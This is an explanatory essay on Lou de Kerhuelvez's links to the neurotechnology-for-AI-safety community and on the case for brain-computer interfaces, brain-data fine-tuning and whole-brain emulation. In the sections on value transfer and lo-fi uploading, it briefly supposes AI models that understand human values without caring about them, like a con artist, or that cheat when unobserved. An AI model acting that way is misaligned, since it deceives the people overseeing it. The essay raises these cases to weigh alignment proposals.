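# Lou de Kerhuelvez and the case for neurotechnology and whole-brain emulation as AI safety strategies

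## Lou de Kerhuelvez's work and the public record on neurotechnology

Lou de Kerhuelvez, who also goes by Lou Viquerat de Kerhuelvez, organizes programs and gatherings for people working on emerging technology. They manage programs and sit on the board at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), a nonprofit that studies whether computers could be conscious. Earlier they worked for the Foresight Institute, a research organization that runs grants, prizes and workshops in fields from nanotechnology to AI safety. They also started Shift Grants, a small funding program whose areas include neurotechnology.

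Neurotechnology means tools that record, map, stimulate or model the brain. A group of funders, neuroscientists and futurists, many of them connected to Foresight, has argued that such tools could make advanced AI safer. De Kerhuelvez has worked close to this group, but there appears to be no public essay, talk transcript or interview in which De Kerhuelvez personally makes the argument. The published versions come from Foresight, its partner organizations and individual researchers.

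### The vocabulary

Most of what follows responds to the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before anyone knows how to align it. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers or users intend and value.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer, such as the implanted electrodes that let a paralyzed person move a cursor. Whole-brain emulation (WBE), a far more ambitious goal, would be software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires an emulation to behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales, which rules out software that only passes for a person in a short chat.

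Lo-fi uploading is a related but cheaper approach than whole-brain emulation. A developer trains a model to imitate an individual from records of their behavior, such as a lifetime of video, with little or no brain scanning. Foresight Institute's call for grant proposals uses "lo-fi" a little differently, for brain emulations that simulate human-like cognition without reproducing the brain's full structure. Under that definition, the emulation doesn't have to resemble a particular person.

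Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Suppose a new kind of vaccine and an engineered pathogen are each ten years away. If funding brings the vaccine forward to year seven, it will be available three years before the pathogen, even if nothing delays the pathogen. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin built on this idea in 2023 with d/acc, a program for accelerating defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential technology.

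### From Foresight to machine consciousness

Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. De Kerhuelvez's job there was largely to build its community. In an older staff biography, which uses "they" for de Kerhuelvez, the institute credits them with hosting Vision Weekend Europe and a Paris workshop on decentralized science, and with promoting its mission through media and conferences. The biography also describes doctoral research on "network sovereignties", political communities that people organize through digital networks instead of territory, but it doesn't mention neurotechnology.

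Live Forever Club's directory entry *Lou de Kerhuelvez* (2023) lists de Kerhuelvez as a program director at Foresight Institute as of December 9, 2023. The web address of their old staff page contains another title, director of meta projects. By June 2026, the staff list on Foresight's *About* page no longer included them, but no public source gives the date they left.

Their post at CIMC is easier to confirm. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* (2026), a profile indexed in May 2026, lists de Kerhuelvez as a board director in charge of programs and the AI researcher Joscha Bach as the lead on vision and direction. The institute seems to have opened in spring 2025. Its researcher Hikari Sorensen joined at the launch and has worked there since April 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Hikari Sorensen*. Deep Tech Week dates the launch to May 30 but gives no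 year.

CIMC works from what it calls the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that a general-purpose computer with enough resources can be conscious if it organizes itself to perceive its own perceiving in a way that makes its overall state more coherent. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* proposes to test such ideas by building and analyzing artificial systems, without relying on outward behavior alone.

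Under that hypothesis, consciousness is a pattern of computation, so a faithful software copy of a brain could be conscious too. This somewhat weakens the common objection that the copy would only imitate consciousness. But the institute's stated agenda is to build conscious machines, which doesn't require scanning a brain. The program for its first conference, CIMC's *MC0001* (2026), covered theory, technical implementation, and ethics and governance, with no track for brain recording or emulation. De Kerhuelvez's seat on this board therefore doesn't indicate a position on neurotechnology.

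### De Kerhuelvez in the first person

De Kerhuelvez writes "I'm an avid salonnière" in *Lou Viquerat de Kerhuelvez*, a short first-person profile on Foresight Institute's site. They describe organizing convenings, encouraging conversation across disciplines and giving "the occasional talk". They list their three main projects as CIMC, Shift Grants and Feÿtopia, and don't include Foresight. The mention of CIMC suggests that the profile was written in 2025 or later.

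Feÿtopia is a community at Château du Feÿ, in the Burgundy village of Villecien, and has been active since 2020, according to Second Renaissance's *Feytopia*. De Kerhuelvez calls it an "extitutional commune", a term for groups held together more by relationships than by formal rules. It runs from January to May each year, and De Kerhuelvez works on its governance, coordination and what they call conflict transformation.

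The profile contains nothing about BCIs, emulation, training AI on brain data, or when AGI might arrive. It does show, in de Kerhuelvez's own words, that they care about how people organize themselves.

Two talks might have gone further. The first, Viquerat de Kerhuelvez's *The Foresight Institute 2.0 @ Vision Weekend France 2022* (2022), appears from its title to be about the institute itself, and Foresight's listing has no abstract or transcript. The other was at a transhumanist conference in Utrecht on January 20 and 21, 2024. Live Forever Club's *Transvision Utrecht 2024* (2023) lists de Kerhuelvez as a speaker, along with Anders Sandberg, who helped lead Foresight's emulation workshops, and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the emulation group Carboncopies. Their presence suggests that de Kerhuelvez may have discussed emulation, but the listing has no talk titles, and a talk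 on network states could also have fit a transhumanist conference.

### Shift Grants

The closest documented link between de Kerhuelvez and neurotechnology is a funding program, Shift Grants, which supports d/acc projects. By their own account, de Kerhuelvez started it in partnership with Edge City, an organization that sets up temporary towns where people live and work together for a few weeks. De Kerhuelvez would eventually like the program to become a science and technology department inside these pop-up cities, as part of "new and better human coordination infrastructure for science and tech development".

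The program appears to have launched around March 2025. In a form for prospective applicants, SHIFT Grants promised more than $200,000 in initial funding across six areas: biosecurity, cyber defense, information resilience, physical resilience, neurotech and social technology. Foresight Institute shared the news and the grant sizes in its newsletter. Micro grants of $5,000 to $15,000 pay for prototypes and exploratory experiments. Development grants of $20,000 to $40,000 are for teams that have shown they can execute and that agree to milestones.

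These are small sums for brain research. The $200,000 covers forty of the smallest grants or five of the largest, spread across six fields. Foresight's own AI safety program, which includes neurotechnology, gives out about $5 million a year, roughly twenty-five times as much. A Shift grant could pay for a headset prototype or a pilot study, but not for mapping a mammal's brain.

Neurotechnology is not an obvious defensive technology, because a brain implant doesn't protect people from attack in the ordinary sense, as biosecurity and cyber defense do. Shift didn't explain in its launch materials why it included neurotechnology, but the category was already familiar in d/acc circles. In Bangkok in November 2024, the organizers of a d/acc day at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, had listed "neurotech/longevity" among the defensive technologies, alongside biodefense and physical resilience.

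Other people made the case for including it that day. Juan Benet, the founder of the technology company Protocol Labs, gave a ten-minute talk, *Neurotech* (2024), that presented neurotechnology as humanity's next frontier. A researcher from the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, directly linked the field to AI in the Devcon abstract for *NeuroAI for AI safety*. The researcher argued that AI modeled on the brain can deepen our understanding of the brain, help people build more secure AI and so enable technologies that favor defense.

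The Shift list offers a little evidence of de Kerhuelvez's own view. Someone who starts a fund and lists neurotechnology alongside biosecurity presumably thinks it deserves support. However, Foresight's newsletter credits the launch to three parties (SHIFT, Edge City and a group called Nodes), so the list may well be a joint product. A person could also favor funding neurotechnology for its medical uses, or out of curiosity, while thinking it will do nothing for AI alignment.

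### The LabWeek track description

A more explicit statement dates from a year earlier. Protocol Labs held a conference, LabWeek Field Building, from June 10 to 16, 2024, at Edge Esmeralda, one of Edge City's temporary towns, in Healdsburg, California. Protocol Labs (2024) announced it as a collaboration with Foresight, and Foresight Institute's *April 2024* (2024) newsletter describes Protocol Labs as the instigator and Foresight as the curator. One of the four main tracks covered neurotechnology, WBE and BCI.

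The description of that track appears in three unsigned versions. *Neurotech, WBE, BCI*, a planning document from when the organizers were still sending invitations, includes a promise to highlight the technologies' "potential critical role for AI safety and human-machine cooperation". Nearly the same words appear in the Protocol Labs announcement and the final event listing, Edge City's *Neurotech & AI Day 1* (2024), so all three must draw on a shared draft.

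The final version is more urgent than the plan. Its author added that "AGI timelines are rapidly shortening" and called for a "rapid capability ramp up in the field", but gave no dates or forecast, so it is unclear whether they had five years in mind or twenty. The author also replaced a plan to evaluate which neurotechnologies people could safely advance in the near term with one to evaluate how the technologies "may enhance human capabilities and safety in a globally scalable way". This shifts the focus from which technologies are safe to advance to how much good they could do, though the change may have been routine editing.

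One sentence in the final version is also unclear. The author wrote that neurotechnology could present differential development pathways "to develop AGI". Differential development usually means developing protective technology before dangerous technology, and a BCI that helps people supervise AI would fit that meaning. Here, though, neurotechnology seems to be a route to AGI itself, presumably a safer one than the present route. An example would be an emulated human mind that does AGI-level work. The two approaches would require different research and carry different risks.

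Foresight is the most likely source of the LabWeek text, since it curated the program and had used very similar language elsewhere. On the event page for Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), held in Berkeley that May, the organizers also cited shorter AGI timelines as a reason to speed up BCI and WBE as a form of differential development. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, hosted that workshop with Sandberg. This doesn't prove that either of them wrote the LabWeek text. Someone at Protocol Labs or a Foresight colleague, such as de Kerhuelvez, could have borrowed the wording.

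De Kerhuelvez's connection to LabWeek is circumstantial. Six months before it opened, they were a program director at the institute that curated it, and they later started a fund with the organization behind the town where it took place. Bach, now their colleague at CIMC, was a confirmed speaker, but de Kerhuelvez is not on the speaker lists. The speakers on the opening afternoon of the neurotechnology track were Sumner Norman of Forest Neurotech, Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping group E11 Bio, and Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick of Convergent Research, which sets up focused research organizations (temporary teams that each tackle one scientific bottleneck).

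The conference's final session was meant to turn discussions into projects. In the invitation, LabWeek organizers said they would use a language model to extract proposals for companies, prizes and research organizations from the week's notes. Participants would then split up by area of expertise to rate and improve five proposals of each type. Twenty-one people attended. The hosts are listed only as "Andrew & 3 others", so de Kerhuelvez may or may not have been one of them.

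### Foresight's three arguments

Foresight is the institution that has made this case in print. Its funding request on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, lists Duettmann, Beatrice Erkers and Niamh Peren as the people running its AI safety grants. Around March 2025, Foresight's newsletter listed Peren, who had just given a talk on whole-brain emulation, as the contact for funders who wanted to support more projects. De Kerhuelvez, a former colleague, is not one of the three, and Foresight's grant criteria are not evidence of de Kerhuelvez's own beliefs.

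Foresight Institute wrote in *New 5M RFPs Tickets for Vision Weekend* that better neurotechnology could give people tools to collaborate with AI systems or compete against them. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* program also supports using recordings of brain activity and behavior to fine-tune AI models, in the hope that the models will behave more safely and align more closely with human values. Software minds derived directly from human brains might be aligned with people from the start, so they could reduce the danger from an unaligned AGI if they arrived early enough.

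## Brain-computer interfaces and brain data as aids to AI safety

Foresight's first two arguments are for helping people keep up with AI and for training AI on brain data. Both start with recordings from living brains, but only the first requires people to keep using a device. Progress on one is weak evidence for the other. For example, a perfect speech implant wouldn't show that brain data can teach a model to behave well.

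Both ideas came up in January 2023, when 16 researchers spent two hours listing ways that neurotechnology could help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023) describes six groups of proposals: extracting human knowledge with BCIs, enhancing people, studying how people form values, interleaving human and AI thinking ("cyborgism"), emulating whole brains, and using brain signals as a reward for AI. The participants expected the most helpful approaches to be the slowest and least feasible, but these were quick guesses. The organizers ranked the costs themselves because nobody joined the group assigned to do it.

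### How a BCI could help someone think

Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old climate campaigner, lost his voice to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis. His implant shows how a BCI works. Electrodes record activity in speech-related areas of his brain when he tries to talk. Software decodes that activity into intended sounds and assembles them into words. A computer can then speak the words aloud or send them as an email. He perceives the result through his eyes and ears, as anyone else would.

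Better recording and decoding would let Harrell talk faster. Better computing would give him a more capable assistant, but anyone with a laptop could use the same one. To help him think better, the return step would have to put information into his brain in a form he could use mid-thought, so that he could, for example, recall a fact without reading it. The device would probably also have to record from other brain areas, because an attempt to speak comes near the end of a thought.

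Researchers are working on the return step, sending information into the brain, mostly for medical reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £69 million on 19 teams, according to ARIA's *Precision Neurotechnologies*. Four of the teams are developing ways to read and alter brain activity with electrical and acoustic fields, without touching the brain. The program's call for proposals focused on treating neurological and psychiatric disorders, and calming an overactive circuit is much easier than delivering an idea.

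Scale is another obstacle. In the comments on the workshop write-up, one reader guessed that the most interesting uses would need more than a million precise connections. Norman replied that electrode devices likely to be in people within five years would have hundreds or thousands of channels, tens of thousands at best, with about one neuron per channel. He cited an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons to a million would take about 49 years.

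Electrodes also damage brain tissue. Norman put the "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded, at about 200 for the Utah array, a common research implant. For Neuropixels, a newer probe, it is about 2.5. He and Thiergart were more hopeful about ultrasound and optical methods, which don't require pushing hardware through the brain.

### What people have done with implants

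Harrell's results are probably the best so far for everyday use. He communicated more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words per minute, according to bdnews24.com's *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). That is about 565 hours of talking, or roughly 45 minutes a day. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell works full time and uses the device without researchers present. The underlying study, which NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* credits to Card and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 and had only one participant.

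Another team had two paralyzed people type by attempting movements, which software matched to letters on a standard keyboard. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the faster of the two, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who had ALS, was slower. In September 2026 Paradromics, which makes a fully implanted BCI, announced that its first participant had used the device to choose her own words in real time and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

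In 2023, two other speech implants reached 62 and 78 words per minute, but they got about a quarter of the words wrong. Since then, speech implants have become more accurate and are used more outside the lab, but they haven't become faster.

Vocabularies have grown too, and an error rate alone may not show how much that matters. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed multiplying the chance that the system supports the word a person wants by the information it conveys when it does. Suppose a person might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A flawless decoder with a vocabulary of only 50 of them conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A decoder that supports all 1,000 but is right only half the time conveys 3.98 bits.

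By this measure, a 50-word implant from 2021 conveyed at most 4.7% of the information in the words of everyday spoken English. A 125,000-word system reached 72% in 2023, and an earlier version of the work by Card's team reached 93.7% in 2024. The best of the devices that need no surgery, which used a brain scanner, reached only 3.6%, and it decoded stories people were hearing or watching rather than words they were trying to say.

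The gap between implants and scanners matters for AI safety because the people who would supervise AI are mostly healthy, and few of them would accept brain surgery to do their jobs slightly better. Speech decoders are also still trained on data collected patient by patient, which Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes as a major barrier to wide use.

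### Bandwidth

Converting these speeds to bits per second shows the extent to which faster output could help someone keep up with AI. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that speech carries 39 bits per second across a wide range of languages. English conversation runs at about 160 words per minute, or 2.67 per second, according to Brown University (2023), which works out to about 14.6 bits per word. At Harrell's 56 words per minute, or 0.93 per second, his implant carries about 14 bits per second.

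AI models vary widely in speed. For comparison, suppose that one writes 50 words per second.

| Source of words | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 5 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 14 |
| English conversation | 160 | 39 |
| AI model (assumed speed) | 3,000 | 730 |

The bit figures are rough because the estimate for speech and the word rate come from different studies. At 10 bits per word, Harrell's rate would be 9 bits per second instead of 14. Mineault and colleagues list published rates of 8.69 and 13.33 bits per second for two speech implants, so the range seems about right. The ratios don't depend on the number of bits per word. Harrell communicates at about a third of conversational speed, and the imagined model is about 54 times faster than he is.

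A healthy person's voice is therefore already a better output channel than any of these implants. Even a BCI that matched ordinary speech would be about 19 times slower than the model, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

Critics of the bandwidth argument would add that thought is the bottleneck. Mineault and colleagues cite another estimate, that a wide range of human behavior is limited to about 10 bits per second. It isn't directly comparable with the figure for speech, and neither measures thought. But if people can't form ideas much faster than they can express them, most of a wider channel would go unused. This is especially true of supervision. Someone checking an AI's work has to read it, understand it and notice what is wrong, but needs only one bit to send the verdict, approve or reject.

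The usual reply is that an interface could add memory or computation as well as speed. A mathematician might hold every step of a long proof in mind at once, or two safety researchers might share a half-formed concept without putting it into words. The workshop participants suggested something close to the second idea, brain-to-brain communication for AI researchers. If it worked, it would raise the limit on human thought, and the objection would be much weaker.

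But that reply depends on sending thoughts or memories back into a brain, which none of the results above involve. Phones and AI assistants already give people extra memory and computation, so an implant would have to work better than the same software on a screen. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers the same problems and the same AI assistant, some through an implant and the rest on a screen. The workshop participants didn't expect cyborgism to help alignment much, even if it succeeded.

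A more modest proposal is to use brain signals as a warning. Foresight Institute invites proposals for systems that adjust an AI's behavior in response to a person's neural activity, and for hybrid systems that help supervise high-stakes AI decisions. For example, an AI agent might pause when its operator's brain activity suggests surprise or doubt. This needs very little bandwidth, and a headset might be enough. However, the operator has to notice a problem before their brain can react to it, so a subtle flaw that the operator missed in 10,000 lines of code would produce no alarm.

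### Training a model on brain data

The second argument avoids the bandwidth problem because the recording can happen long before anyone uses the AI. Mineault, who gave the Devcon talk on the same subject, wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* with 14 co-authors, including Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who both spoke at LabWeek. The paper covers several ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including fine-tuning models on brain data.

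Developers mostly train AI models on human behavior, such as the text people write and the answers they prefer. A model can learn to copy this behavior through shortcuts, then fail badly in an unfamiliar situation. Brain recordings contain some trace of how a person reached a decision. Mineault and colleagues compare training on these recordings to process supervision, in which a model is rewarded for its reasoning steps as well as its final answer.

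In the simplest version, a person listens to a story in a brain scanner, and the developer later plays the same story to a model. A small added layer turns the model's internal activity into a prediction of the person's brain activity. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the error. The quantity to minimize can be written as:

L = L_task + λ‖W·h(x) − y‖²

Here x is the story, h(x) is the model's internal activity, W is the added layer and y is the recorded brain activity. L_task is the model's error on its ordinary task, and λ sets the weight given to matching the brain activity. If the developer drops L_task, the model trains on brain data alone. If the developer keeps both terms, the brain term acts as a regularizer, penalizing the model for drifting from humanlike internal activity while it learns something else. Foresight's Neurotechnology for Safe AI grant covers both approaches.

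Mineault and colleagues also suggest more ambitious versions. A language model could learn to generate hidden "brain tokens" that predict the neural activity accompanying human reasoning, and use them to write its answer. A game-playing program could spend more of its search on the moves that human players seem, from their brain activity, to dwell on.

The cost of collecting brain data is a serious difficulty. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, has yielded about 7 bits per second in a text-decoding task, but it needs a dedicated room, technicians and a cooled magnet. Behavioral data can be crowdsourced cheaply. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, people clicked on the important parts of images, and vision models trained on the clicks relied less on brittle details and were harder to fool. To justify its cost, brain data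 would have to offer more information per dollar than behavioral data, or reveal something that behavior can't, such as whether a person giving a flattering answer believes it.

The best recent experiment is on speech. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories from a radio show. They trained two families of speech model, each with 90 million parameters, to predict the brain activity of the three people with the most data, about 16 hours each, and used the other five for testing. For comparison, they trained models on one person's brain data, on the audio alone, and on the internal activity of a language model.

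At best, the tuned models matched brain activity 50% better than the originals. They also needed about a fifth as much fMRI data to make good predictions for a new person, and did better on tasks that depend on meaning. This match, called "brain alignment", is only a correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, adjusted for noise, and has no direct connection to alignment in the safety sense. The models were also tiny by current standards.

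Some evidence suggests that this kind of training teaches a model about the brain and not just the scanner. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that models tuned on fMRI became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which capture much faster activity.

### Whether a match transfers values

Training on brain data can make a model's representations (how it encodes information internally) more like a person's. To be safe, the model must also have the right values, or at least act as though it does. A model could learn to predict the brain activity behind a moral judgment without giving that judgment any weight in its own decisions, just as a skilled con artist understands very well what other people value and uses that knowledge to rob them.

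The most direct test so far found that adding brain data to language models' training didn't reliably improve their answers to ethics questions. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used fMRI recordings of people who read about harmful, impure and neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was. They fine-tuned four models on these recordings, on written ethics questions, or on both, in 450 training runs. With brain data added, RoBERTa-large's average score rose from 79.0% to 80.6% and DeBERTa's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%, but scores varied too much between runs for either difference to be strong evidence of an effect.

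This is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears, because the training also failed to make the models more brainlike. DeBERTa's average correlation with brain activity was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data, so the experiment couldn't show whether a better match improves moral judgment. Mineault and colleagues think there may have been too little data. They recommend at least tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds.

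Moussa and Toneva improved the match between models and brain activity but didn't test the models' values. Karpov and colleagues did test moral judgment, but were unable to improve the match. A useful experiment would do both. It would train one copy of a model on brain recordings and another on the same people's spoken judgments, then test which behaves better in new situations, including ones where it could gain by cheating. If the two copies behaved alike, the brain recordings would have added nothing beyond what the spoken judgments provided.

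At Foresight Institute's 2023 emulation workshop, a group working on BCIs for alignment acknowledged that the field had little human data, little funding and few testable hypotheses, according to the institute. The group included Norman and two future co-authors of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng. That paper still found no clear demonstration of brain-data fine-tuning that was directly relevant to safety.

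Even if the transfer worked, researchers would have to choose whose brain to copy from. Mineault and colleagues point out that people wage war, favor their own groups and are easy to manipulate, so they propose copying only selected traits, such as cooperation. But brain recordings aren't labeled to show which parts are worth keeping. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good behavior and check that the model had learned it, which is much of the alignment problem the brain data was meant to solve.

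## Whole-brain emulation as human-based machine intelligence

Foresight's third argument is for copying the whole brain, which spares developers from choosing which human traits to copy, a choice they must make when training AI on brain data. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the result as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

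### The case for copying people

Duettmann and Sandberg brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for that workshop in May 2023 and about sixty people to the Berkeley workshop a year later. At Berkeley, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that a successful emulation should have the same values as a biological human, so its makers wouldn't need to specify them. Rao reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) that a group planning a new emulation roadmap hoped for minds that were "aligned by default" and had superhuman abilities.

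David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for uploading people at the 2023 workshop. He later discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host who posts as jacobjacob in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The host argued that people usually try to slow AI down or make alignment researchers more productive, while uploading would let them run the researchers faster. A hundred copies of one trusted researcher, each at five times normal speed, would do 500 years of work in a year.

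The participants also gave a reason to expect a copy to keep behaving like a human in unfamiliar situations. Unlike a model trained to imitate someone, an emulation would contain the mechanisms that produce the person's brain activity, so it should reach an answer the way that person does. One participant argued that if an emulated researcher went wrong, the failure would probably be recognizably human. Most people have years of practice at noticing when a colleague is exhausted or hiding something.

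All this assumes that emulation arrives before AGI, but emulation is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a high-fidelity route to emulation that starts with a living brain. Researchers record the brain's activity to tune and test the model later. After death, they fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then remove it and cut it into slices, often tens of nanometers thick, which destroys it.

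Next they image the slices. Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. An alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can see the same detail. A participant in the uploading dialogue calculated that a human brain, expanded 11-fold in each direction, would fill 1.9 cubic meters. If each microscope covers a hundred-trillionth of a cubic meter per second, finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a skeptical 2026 essay written with help from the AI model Claude, estimates that 16,000 could do it in one year if someone can combine the fastest optics with the best way of preparing tissue.

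Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. For a mouse brain, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading in *Building Brains on a Computer*. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better AI has since made proofreading about as cheap as imaging, at least for a cubic millimeter of tissue. The largest human sample imaged in this detail is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

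A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but the model must also capture how each cell responds to its inputs. The dialogue includes an argument about how much detail this takes. People react so quickly that the signals behind a thought must be electrical, except where chemicals cross the gap at a synapse. Electrical signals depend on proteins in the cell membrane, and those proteins vary from cell to cell. One participant estimated about a 70% chance that mapping these proteins will be a serious obstacle, and about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells.

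A map of synapses may leave out some of the signaling between neurons. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley reported that in a small roundworm, synapses directly connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Chemicals that spread beyond the synapses may explain some of the other correlations.

Finally, researchers turn the data into equations and run them. A common, simple model of a neuron is:

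τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼsⱼ

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ sets how quickly it returns there. Each sⱼ is a signal from another neuron, and wⱼ is the strength of the connection from that neuron. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. If the connection strengths never change, the model can respond to signals but can't learn.

To test the model, researchers compare its activity with recordings they held back, then connect it to a simulated body and compare its behavior with the original's. Zanichelli and colleagues call the model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of the behavior, and a simulation if it matches just the outputs.

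### Lo-fi uploading

By that definition, lo-fi uploading produces simulations, at least when it relies on behavior alone. A team at the 2023 workshop proposed trying it on a mouse for about $10 million. They would record video and audio of the mouse's whole life, train a neural network to act like the mouse, and then compare the network with the mouse, by then two years old, on tasks new to both. They would also scan the mouse's brain at the end as a check.

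Other versions add brain recordings. Catalin Mitelut, a Foresight grantee, planned to train a model on rodents' behavior and neural activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain. It also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

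Foresight has funded both routes. Its other grantees at Berkeley were Logan Collins, who is working on faster X-ray imaging of expanded tissue, and Roman Bauer, who wants to grow a simulated brain from a single simulated cell. In 2024 the institute also announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain and proposed a $20 million program of emulation grants and prizes.

Lo-fi uploading is attractive because it could be quicker and cheaper, and would use the same tools as ordinary AI. But behavior reveals little about its causes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up a memory, while a true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

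The same problem applies to values. If a lifetime of video shows someone turning down every bribe, they might be honest, or they might be afraid of getting caught. A model could fit the video perfectly under either explanation, and the difference would appear only when it had a chance to cheat unobserved. A high-fidelity copy should contain the real reason, but if it had the right wiring and the wrong chemistry, it might know everything the person valued and care less about it. Rao reports that the high-fidelity group at Berkeley considered its own approach safer.

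### What researchers have emulated so far

The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the roughly 300 neurons in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long. The model controls a simulated body with 96 muscles and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes along a chemical trail. Its developers checked their cell models against laboratory recordings for five neurons and inferred the rest from cells with similar functions. BAAIWorm can't learn and doesn't represent any particular worm.

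Fly emulations have reached higher neuron counts. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, wired according to a real fruit fly's brain. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the model walks, turns and grooms its antennae in a simulated body, with a behavior accuracy of 91%. The model can't form memories. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviors the company scored and how well a cruder model would have done.

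A newer map covers 166,700 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system. Within weeks, programmers had connected versions of the fly's wiring to *Minecraft*, *Doom* and trading bots, according to *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026). These demonstrations can't be compared with the original behavior, because real flies don't play video games or trade.

For larger brains, most progress has been on separate parts of the emulation process. In mice, the largest densely mapped volume is a cubic millimeter of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A 2024 project simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of real-time speed. This was a test of computing power, since no one has a wiring diagram of a whole human brain.

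A better test of the alignment argument, raised in the uploading dialogue, would be to teach a worm where to find food, upload it, and check whether the copy remembers. No emulation of any animal appears to have passed such a test in published work. The fly results offer little evidence that an emulation would preserve a person's values, because walking and grooming are largely inborn in a fly, while a person's values depend partly on experience.

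### From a faithful copy to a safe one

An emulation could reproduce a brain's wiring accurately but not the way it learns. The skeptical 2026 essay contrasts moment-to-moment thinking, which is fairly robust, with the rules by which experience changes the brain. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter emotion or memory through small chemical changes. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal in its first interview but have a different personality after a year.

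Developers could avoid this by freezing the connections. Dalrymple expects they may have no choice, because every uploading process he knows of would probably produce minds that can't learn or form memories. Readers commenting on the dialogue argued about how much such a mind could do. A math olympiad champion frozen on the way into the exam might still do well, but a frozen physicist couldn't spend months building a new theory. Developers might get around this by breaking research into pieces small enough to finish without long-term memory, though Dalrymple was very unsure whether that works. He added that he didn't think uploading would save the world even with working memory, which was part of why he had stopped pursuing it.

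The promised speed is also in doubt. A detailed simulation has to update every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at five times human speed each update must finish in 20 microseconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the calculation alone takes 11 microseconds on 20,000 high-end chips, which leaves nine for the chips to exchange data. At ten times human speed, each update would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation needs. Simpler neuron models or better hardware could allow higher speeds, and the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to run much faster than people. But at five times human speed, a century of research would take 20 years. One commenter on the dialogue guessed that even a full century would end with researchers choosing a plausible but wrong solution that kills everyone.

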